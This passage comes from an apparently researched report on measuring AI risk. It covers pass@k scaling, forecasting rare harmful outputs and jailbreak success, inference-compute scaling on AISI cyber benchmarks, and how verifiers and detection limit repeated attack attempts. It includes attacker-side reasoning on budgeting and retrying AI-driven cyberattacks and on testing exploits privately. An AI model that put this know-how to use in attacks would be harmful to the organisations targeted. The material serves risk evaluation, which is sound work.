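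Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that failure on each individual problem in Brown and colleagues' data fell exponentially, as the formula implies, and that the power law appeared only in the average. They attribute this to a small fraction of problems with extremely low success rates, which slow the fall in the average failure rate long after the model has solved the others.

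After k attempts, a model has probably solved most of the tasks with a success rate well above 1/k and few of those with a rate well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with a rate below 1/k. In the spread set, 62% of tasks have a rate below 1 in 100, and 59% remain unsolved after 100 attempts. About 49% have a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 47% remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model begins to solve another group of harder tasks.

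Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>. For a Beta distribution, b is the first of its two numbers, so it is 0.1 in the spread set. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces that set's unsolved share by only about a fifth, and halving it takes roughly 1,000 times as many attempts. In the even set, seven more attempts are enough to halve the unsolved share.

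The power law fails when a benchmark lacks these very hard tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied data on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. For several leading models of 2024, average success against a set of 159 harmful requests followed a power law. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, failures fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline. The law also fails in the other direction when some tasks are impossible for the model, because pass@k stops rising once the model has solved the rest.

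### Predicting more attempts than anyone has made

An evaluator who can run only 16 attempts per task may want to estimate the chance of at least one success in 1,000. One common method is to plot the logarithm of −log(pass@k) against the logarithm of k, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues criticise this method because the plotted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and because some points are much noisier than others. They add that some benchmarks do not follow a power law, and that even where one holds for large k, results from a few attempts may come from a range where the curve has a different slope.

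Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated how success rates vary across tasks and calculated pass@k from that distribution. In simulated data with a known exponent, their method's error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's. Kazdan and colleagues, an overlapping team, fitted a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each task and gave more attempts to the tasks that had proved hardest for the model. These tasks matter most for predictions at large k. A task with a success rate of 25% or 75% is almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts, but a rate of 0.01% gives about a 10% chance of success and a rate of 0.1% gives about a 63% chance. Kazdan and colleagues compared their predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per problem, and report that their method did at least as well as the alternatives for every model, budget and value of k they tried.

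Such forecasts still depend on an assumption about the hardest tasks that the data can't fully check. Suppose that 10% of the tasks on one benchmark have a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, 1% of the tasks on another have a success rate of 1%, and the remaining tasks on both are impossible. With 16 attempts per task, a model would solve about 0.15% of the tasks on either benchmark, and an evaluator with a few hundred tasks could not tell the two apart. With 1,000 attempts per task, it would solve about 6% on the first and 1% on the second.

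Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n attempts per task generally cannot determine pass@k for any k larger than n, even with unlimited tasks. The counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates, and different distributions can share all of these. For example, one attempt per task cannot distinguish the three sets with an average of 10%. Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data to calculate which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts per problem. The highest such rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the most favourable of four cases, and over 2,600 times the lowest in the least favourable.

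This is consistent with Kazdan and colleagues' results. Their method works when a Beta distribution describes the tasks, and it may describe their benchmarks quite well, but a new set of dangerous tasks may not fit one. Singh and Singh recommend reporting separately the measurements, the range of values they allow, and any forecast that relies on a model of the distribution. For GPT-6 Astra, the four attempts per program support a pass@4 of 99%, but they are little evidence of whether another hundred attempts would solve the last two versions.

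### From a few hundred requests to many thousands

A company with millions of users faces a related problem, because most of their requests differ and each has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. A test of a few hundred requests may include none of the rare ones that produce one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict those rare cases from such a test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they used Claude models from 2024. In their main experiments, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested two finished models, which had been trained to refuse such requests, and the base versions of both from before that training. The finished models' results reflect how often the training fails as well as the models' knowledge.

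The researchers first measured the probability, p, that each request in a small test would produce a particular harmful answer. They assumed that −log(p) for the most successful of n requests falls as a power law in n, and they estimated the trend from the ten highest probabilities in each test. For example, suppose the best request in 100 works 0.01% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. The tenfold increase in requests has then halved −log(p). If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the best request in 10,000 will work 10% of the time, and the best in 100,000 will work 32% of the time.

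They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. But the average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results on a transformed scale instead of following the highest ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may rely on them in deciding to release a model.

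Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send many different requests once each. This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one, because small probabilities add up. When they used 1,000 test requests to predict the chance for up to 500,000 requests in use, their predictions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact answer, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings that are just as harmful. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any request would work more than half the time.

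The largest of these forecasts covered fewer than a million requests, while Jones and colleagues note that models in use answer billions a day. The requests in the test and in the simulated use also came from the same source, so the forecasts apply to more requests of the same kind. The researchers did not test the forecasts against an attacker who changes approach after seeing which requests fail.

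## How success grows with the compute spent on a task

An attacker who can pay for 100 million tokens could let a model use them all in one long attempt or in ten separate attempts of ten million each. Both plans use about the same amount of *inference compute*, the computing a model does when someone uses it rather than during training. *Serial* compute goes into a single attempt and gives the model time to explore and correct its mistakes, while *parallel* compute is divided among separate attempts that each start fresh.

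Whether one long attempt or several short ones are more likely to succeed depends on how the chance of success rises with the length of an attempt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of taking over a network within ten million tokens and a 30% chance within 100 million. Ten independent short attempts use the same total as one long attempt, but have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the attack needs at least 30 million tokens, however, only the long attempt can succeed.

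### Building the curve

To find out how success depends on budget, evaluators don't have to run a separate test at every budget. They can give each attempt a large budget, record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and work out which attempts would have succeeded under any smaller limit:

success rate at budget t = attempts that first succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

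Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each limited to ten million tokens, and three succeed, after two, six and nine million tokens. The success rate is zero for limits below two million, 20% from two million, 40% from six million and 60% from nine million. Plotting these rates against the limit gives a *cumulative success curve*. The curve for a whole benchmark averages over the attempts at all its tasks.

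This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller limit. A model told that its limit is small may take a quicker route, in which case the curve understates what it can do with little compute. The curve also can't go down, because an attempt that has succeeded still counts as a success even if the model later replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

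In a study AISI published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues built such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Three of the models were from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The researchers added existing AISI data from The Last Ones and from 71 shorter cyber tasks, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text that proves it broke in.

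The token limits were set well above the usual ones for most of these benchmarks. The limits also count the tokens a model reads, so a model that rereads its earlier work at each step uses them up quickly. The table gives the average gain from raising the limit, with both kinds of attempt combined.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
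| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems. They report an average gain of 11.7 plus or minus 11.0 points, which is about one and a half more problems solved. They also warn that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

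The TerminalBench gain looks small partly because the token limit rose by only about a third. If success kept rising at the same rate for each proportional increase in tokens, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about 1 point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it counts from one million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues instead count from the top of the usual range, which they had to estimate from published limits on time or number of steps.

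Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, even though the raised limit was over 600 times the usual one. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The models had no tools for checking their medical advice on HealthBench. Even when they learned their score after each answer, the gain was only 0.5 points.

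### More than one answer in the same attempt

In the main experiment, models could submit an answer, reason further and submit another, up to 999 times within one attempt. Runs with feedback showed the model whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, while runs without feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A separate model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

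Letting models answer again raised success on all five benchmarks, by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and up to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. The effect of feedback may vary because a model can often test a program for itself, but can't check a fact about an obscure subject without tools.

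Feedback can also reduce the number of answers a model needs. On TerminalBench, models with feedback reached 90% of the gain from repeated answers by their fifth answer, while those without it needed up to 14. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three answers were enough with or without feedback. After that, the models mostly repeated themselves. Without feedback, this repetition ended 94% of FrontierMath attempts and all HealthBench attempts before the tokens ran out.

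An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model did not identify which one. The results without feedback therefore assume that someone else can pick out the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in these attempts, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the rates did not fall.

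### One long attempt or ten short ones

The researchers also used these attempts to compare serial and parallel compute. They took the raised limit for each benchmark as the total budget and compared one attempt that could use all of it with ten attempts that could each use a tenth. On FrontierMath, for example, they compared one attempt of ten million tokens with ten of one million each. The ten short attempts counted as a success if at least one succeeded.

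| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget above which ten short attempts do better (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

On average, ten short attempts did better on every benchmark at the full budget, but on three of them the difference was small and appeared only near the top of the range. On those three, the model has to write files, run programs and build on the results, so an attempt that ends before it has set up its work is wasted. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a model can give a complete answer in a few thousand tokens, so a small share of the budget is enough for a real attempt.

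Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into many short attempts, because they made better use of a long one. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. A 2025 result that favoured many short attempts may therefore not hold for a current model.

More attempts also mean more chances for a grading error. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with those of two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam it wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain a gain of 19 points. Its HealthBench grades were much less reliable. On a scale that runs up to 1, about 17% were more than 0.2 too high, and a similar share were more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue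 that these errors cancel out. They would in a simple average, but the best of ten attempts is likely to be one that the grader overrated, so part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench may come from grading errors.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model may have a higher curve than an older one because it solves tasks the older model could not, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as *reach*, the share of tasks a model solves at least twice; *reliability*, the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks; and *efficiency*, the number of tokens the model writes to solve them. They left out The Last Ones, which is a single task.

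Reach increased on all six remaining benchmarks. Between the oldest and newest models, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points on the short cyber tasks, about 25 on TerminalBench, and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability increased on every benchmark except HealthBench. It rose by about 22 points on the cyber tasks and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro.

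Efficiency improved on only four of the six benchmarks. The newest models wrote about 75% fewer tokens than the oldest to solve a cyber task, but efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Efficiency comparisons can mislead because a model that reaches harder tasks will also use more tokens on them. On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest models still wrote about 60% fewer tokens.

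These averages include declines on some tasks. In AISI's data, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Cyber tasks that need tens of millions of tokens

AISI had already seen signs that its usual token limits were too low. In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until then, larger budgets had rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

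AISI found that success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain takes many more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the shape of the curve could change with more data.

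No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded no successes for any model, including those that took over the whole network with larger budgets.

The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the model reaches a stated success rate. AISI reports that one recent model's 80% horizon on the short cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about two hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Testing only at the lower budget would have underestimated both what the newest models could do and how quickly models were improving.

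A fixed token limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. Tokens rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The guide is at best very approximate, because it rises faster than AISI's fitted trend. Under that trend, an hour-long task should need at most about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The data leave out any task that no model solved within its budget.

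### Larger tasks and less efficient work

Models may use more compute because they are taking on larger tasks, just as a builder spends longer on a house extension than on a garden wall, or because they need more compute for the same amount of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second case, and measures it by the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge.

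Suppose a human expert charges $100 an hour, and a model costs $5 for a one-hour task and $50 for a ten-hour task. The model costs 5% as much as the human in both cases. If the ten-hour task cost $500, the model would cost 50% as much as the human, and a few more increases like that would make the human cheaper. Redwood Research expects a given model's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra compute helps less and less. It suspects that most progress during 2025 came from models that could do longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. Its graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the difference between a steady fraction and a rising one but don't show how much each contributed to that progress.

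In AISI's comparison of tokens with human time, the tokens needed rose no faster than the length of the task, which fits the idea that larger tasks simply take more work. But its horizon estimates suggest that models also fail at long tasks for reasons other than a lack of tokens, such as mistakes from which they don't recover. If tokens were the only limit, 20 times the budget would allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the 80% horizons rose only six- or sevenfold.

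Either way, a low token limit understates what a model can do. The distinction matters more for estimating the cost of an attack. If the cost stays at a small, steady fraction of an expert's fee, a large attack is still cheap for anyone who could have hired the expert. If that fraction rises steeply, the hardest attacks may be possible in a test but too expensive for most attackers.

### Where the curves flatten

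McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if the gain from the last doubling of the budget implied that another tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point. By this rule, all six models tested on TerminalBench and all ten tested on the short cyber tasks were still improving at the budget limit, so their highest scores are lower bounds on what they could do with more tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

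On The Last Ones, two of five models stopped improving as they were given more tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low number of completed steps, probably because it couldn't do the rest, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off near the end of the attack. The setup can also flatten a curve, and with a better scaffold the same models might have made progress with the extra tokens.

Readers of published results often can't tell whether a score comes from the flat part of the curve of success against compute. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources describing runs of these benchmarks, and 42 of them did not give a token limit.

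Training also affects how much extra tokens can improve a model's score. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published benchmark scores with the number of tokens models used to achieve them. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about a tenth as much compute as the others needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score the others reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. In every half-year period studied, gains shrank and eventually stopped as token use rose.

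Most of his curves join the results of different models, so they don't show what would happen if one model had a larger budget. A cleaner comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each run at three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model, which took nine times as much compute to train, scored higher at every token budget. On a scientific coding benchmark, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token.

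These plateaus apply to the models and tools of the time. Ruiloba Portilla found that the budget at which scores peaked generally grew from one period to the next. He also estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimates varied widely. A level of performance that only a wealthy attacker can afford today may therefore be affordable for many others a year later.

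### Cost per success

A success rate doesn't measure what the failures cost, so Irregular proposed *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number that succeeded. The hypothetical figures below show how it changes with the token limit on each attempt. A model makes 100 attempts at a task, at $1 per million tokens. Each attempt ends when it succeeds or reaches the limit, and each success comes, on average, halfway between one limit in the table and the next.

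| Limit per attempt (tokens) | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $498 | $498 |
| 20 million | 20 | $1,840 | $92 |
| 50 million | 30 | $4,090 | $136 |
| 100 million | 32 | $7,540 | $236 |

With a limit of five million tokens, almost every attempt ends before the model can finish, so an attacker pays for 100 attempts to get one success. At 20 million, many attempts have had time to succeed. Above that, most of the extra money goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a hopeless plan. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 million costs another $2,250 and yields ten more successes, or $225 each, well above the average cost per success at 20 million. An attacker who can restart at no other cost would therefore get the most successes for the money by stopping each attempt after about 20 million tokens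 and starting again.

AISI and Irregular plotted cost per success for their difficult tasks, and AISI found the same fall and rise. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point on the curve so that they can measure capability without overspending. Stopping there is sensible for estimating what a success costs, but it can miss successes that matter for safety. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens would report a success rate of 20%, although the model can reach 32%. If the data came from many tasks, the tasks she missed would tend to be the hardest.

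Single runs in these tests were cheap. AISI's runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. Evaluations become expensive because evaluators must run many tasks and repeat each one.

### Zero Energy

Attempts at the Zero Energy test of late 2026 were much longer than those on most of these benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. A limit of about 73 million tokens would therefore have stopped roughly half of its runs and cut its success rate to about 50%. The limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI used for years of comparisons on shorter cyber tasks is about 3% of what the median run needed.

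Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test, which took five months to design, build and secure. The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, so they exclude anything an attacker would have to spend on getting into a network or around the model's safeguards.

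The three models in the test differed in success rate and cost. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at Zero Energy in that setup. That doesn't rule out success with a much larger budget, just as failing every run of The Last Ones at ten million tokens would not have ruled out success at 100 million. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed (Mathur reports that an infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short), but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's cost, though 12 runs are too few to rule out a true success rate as low as 74%.

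AISI says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve on these results. But several features of the test made it easier than a real attack, so success probably took less compute. The faulty router let the models skip the outer machines, and nobody knows how many tokens getting past them would have taken. The models also only had to recover a scrambled form of one administrator's password. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

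The models could also work for as long as they needed, because the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond. A real attacker may not get 15 uninterrupted hours. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that defenders could detect attacks like these, but that detection helps only if they react in time. If they do, the attacker has wasted the tokens used on that attempt and has to start again against defenders who now expect him.

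## When repeated attempts help an attacker and when they do not

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts are more than 99% likely to include at least one success. An attacker has those odds only if he can tell which attempt worked, can continue after failures and has the resources for all 100 attempts. Someone guessing the code of a stolen bicycle lock easily meets these conditions, because the lock either opens or doesn't and a wrong guess only loses him time. A novice trying to make a virus in a laboratory may meet none of them.

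### Recognising a success

A *verifier* is whatever tells the user which attempt succeeded, such as a program that runs or a password that opens. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts wrong answers at a rate f, and the user stops at the first answer it accepts. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that the first accepted answer is right is therefore:

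p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 5%, this is 51%. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, because extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something but don't make the accepted answer any more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts, which produces these figures for p = f = 5%:

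| Attempts allowed | At least one right answer (pass@k) | User ends up with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |

When successes are rare, the user needs a much better verifier. If the model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts and the verifier still accepts 5% of wrong answers, the first accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. To be 90% sure that answer is right, the user would need a verifier that accepts no more than about one in 1,800 wrong answers.

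Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using simple programming tasks and models available at the time. Each task's original tests served as the verifier, and a larger hidden set checked whether accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models catch up.

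The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and set a penalty for each wrong program that the verifier accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

The formula gives the same accuracy for every attempt because it describes one task with a fixed p. But a user usually doesn't know whether her task is easy or hard for the model, and across a mix of tasks, answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with numbers based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their example, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier accepts a quarter of wrong answers. An answer accepted on the first attempt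 is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for an answer first accepted on the second attempt and 42% on the third. By the third attempt, almost all the easy tasks already have an accepted answer, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard.

Later research found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts a model had needed before its first accepted answer, the more often that answer was wrong, and AI judges underestimated how often such answers were wrong. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematical problems, but a majority vote among its answers was right for only about 43% of them.

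Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help, because their mistakes are correlated. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on another mathematical benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a way to combine several weak verifiers, but notes that a verifier's strength can vary between questions.

A verifier can also reject right answers. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less serious, since the user can generate more answers until the verifier accepts a right one. That holds if the verifier never accepts wrong answers, but otherwise, each time it rejects a right answer, it could accept a wrong one next. In the example with p = f = 5%, a verifier that also rejected half of the right answers would lower the user's chance of getting a right answer from 51% to 34%.

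These limits apply to a user who has to act on the first accepted answer. An attacker who can try a stolen password, see it fail and go back for another can use the login page as a nearly perfect verifier, though a failed login may alert someone. AISI's runs without feedback in effect assumed this kind of attacker.

### Surviving the failures

Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, because the defenders shut the attacker out or the police arrest him. An attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise leaves him free to try again. If he keeps going until one of the first two happens, his probability of eventual success is:

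p / (p + (1 − p)d) = p / (p + d − pd)

This is the verifier formula with d in place of f. In both cases, the search can end in two ways, and the chance of eventual success depends on how likely each is on a given attempt. With p at 5%, eventual success is certain if d is zero, but its probability falls to 51% if d is 5% and to about 10% if d is 50%. If every failure ends the campaign, the attacker gets only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success.

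When successes are rare, even a small risk that a failure ends the campaign can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of succeeding. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts is almost certain to succeed eventually if it can keep trying, but its chance falls to 33% if each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign.

A risk modeller has to decide whether detection ends the attacker's whole campaign or only his attack on one company. An arrest stops all his attacks, but a company that shuts him out protects only itself. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of getting him shut out, he has about a 10% chance of breaking into any one company. If he can move on each time he is shut out, he has an 86% chance of breaking into at least one of 20 companies, assuming they are equally hard to attack and the outcomes are independent.

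Evaluators can normally treat d as zero because they reset the test between attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the standard estimate of pass@k is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If a company notices an attacker and changes its passwords, the attacker can't undo that before trying again.

He can avoid some of the risk by testing attacks on his own copy of the target's software. Suppose the test, as in the first example, accepts every working attack and 5% of the others. Only 5% of the model's attacks work, but 51% of those that pass the test do. If he uses only attacks that pass, and each failure against the real target still has a 50% chance of ending the campaign, his chance of eventual success rises from about 10% to 68%. So a test too unreliable to be trusted on its own can still be very useful to him, as long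 as his copy closely resembles the target.

### Retrying a step or restarting the attack

How much repeated attempts help also depends on how much work a failure destroys. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the same number as The Last Ones, and each step works 95% of the time. An attacker who gets one try at each step completes all 32 only 19% of the time. With up to three tries at each step, the chance that a given step fails every time is 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or about 1 in 8,000, and the attacker completes the attack 99.6% of the time.

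The retries add little work, because he needs only about 34 tries on average to get through the 32 steps. Restarting from the beginning is far less efficient. Three complete attempts without retries give him only a 48% chance of at least one success, and he would need 26 to reach 99.6%.

An attacker can retry a step only if he notices that it failed and the failure leaves him able to continue. If each failed try has a 5% chance of ending the attack, three tries per step give him a 92% chance of completing all 32 steps. If each failed try has a 50% chance of ending the attack, his chance of completing them falls to 44%.

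Alarms carried no penalty in The Last Ones, so Claude Mythos Preview could retry steps freely within each attempt. Its 30% success rate already includes the benefit of those retries, and counting that benefit a second time would overstate the risk. On a defended network, even a first attempt could succeed well under 30% of the time, because each mistake the model recovered from in the test would have given defenders a chance to notice the attack.

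### Software attacks

Some cyberattacks come close to meeting all the conditions. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes asking agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write programs that exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Together, the agents wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios with different goals and protections. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four.

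Heelan's check for one of the goals shows why exploits are easy to verify. QuickJS normally can't connect to a network or start another program, so he set up a listener on the same machine. If it received a connection, the exploit had worked. This check needed no human judgement and had a close to zero chance of accepting a useless exploit.

Failed runs were harmless because the agents worked on a private copy of the software, and each run was cheap. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run that used all 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest scenario in a run that took just over three hours and cost about $50, or nearer $150 including the other runs going on at the same time. He cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, so the results don't prove that the same models could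 break into those browsers.

Heelan separates this kind of work, which an agent can do in private and use later, from work inside a victim's network. Moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data all require some trial and error on the real network, where one wrong action can get the intruder thrown out. Heelan says his experiments provide less information about these tasks. AISI's simulated networks test such tasks, but no security team responds, so they measure success with d close to zero. An intruder can usually tell when he has obtained an administrator's password, but it is much harder for him to tell whether anyone is watching, and so how many more mistakes he can make before he is thrown out.

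### Laboratory biology

With a success rate of 5%, the first success takes 20 attempts on average. At $30 an attempt, that would cost $600. If each attempt took three weeks in a laboratory, 20 attempts would take more than a year, on top of the cost of materials. Errors can also be hard to find, because a wrong reagent may look just like the right one and a failed experiment doesn't necessarily show which step went wrong.

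Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models helped beginners under such conditions. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but had only 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

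The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

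The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

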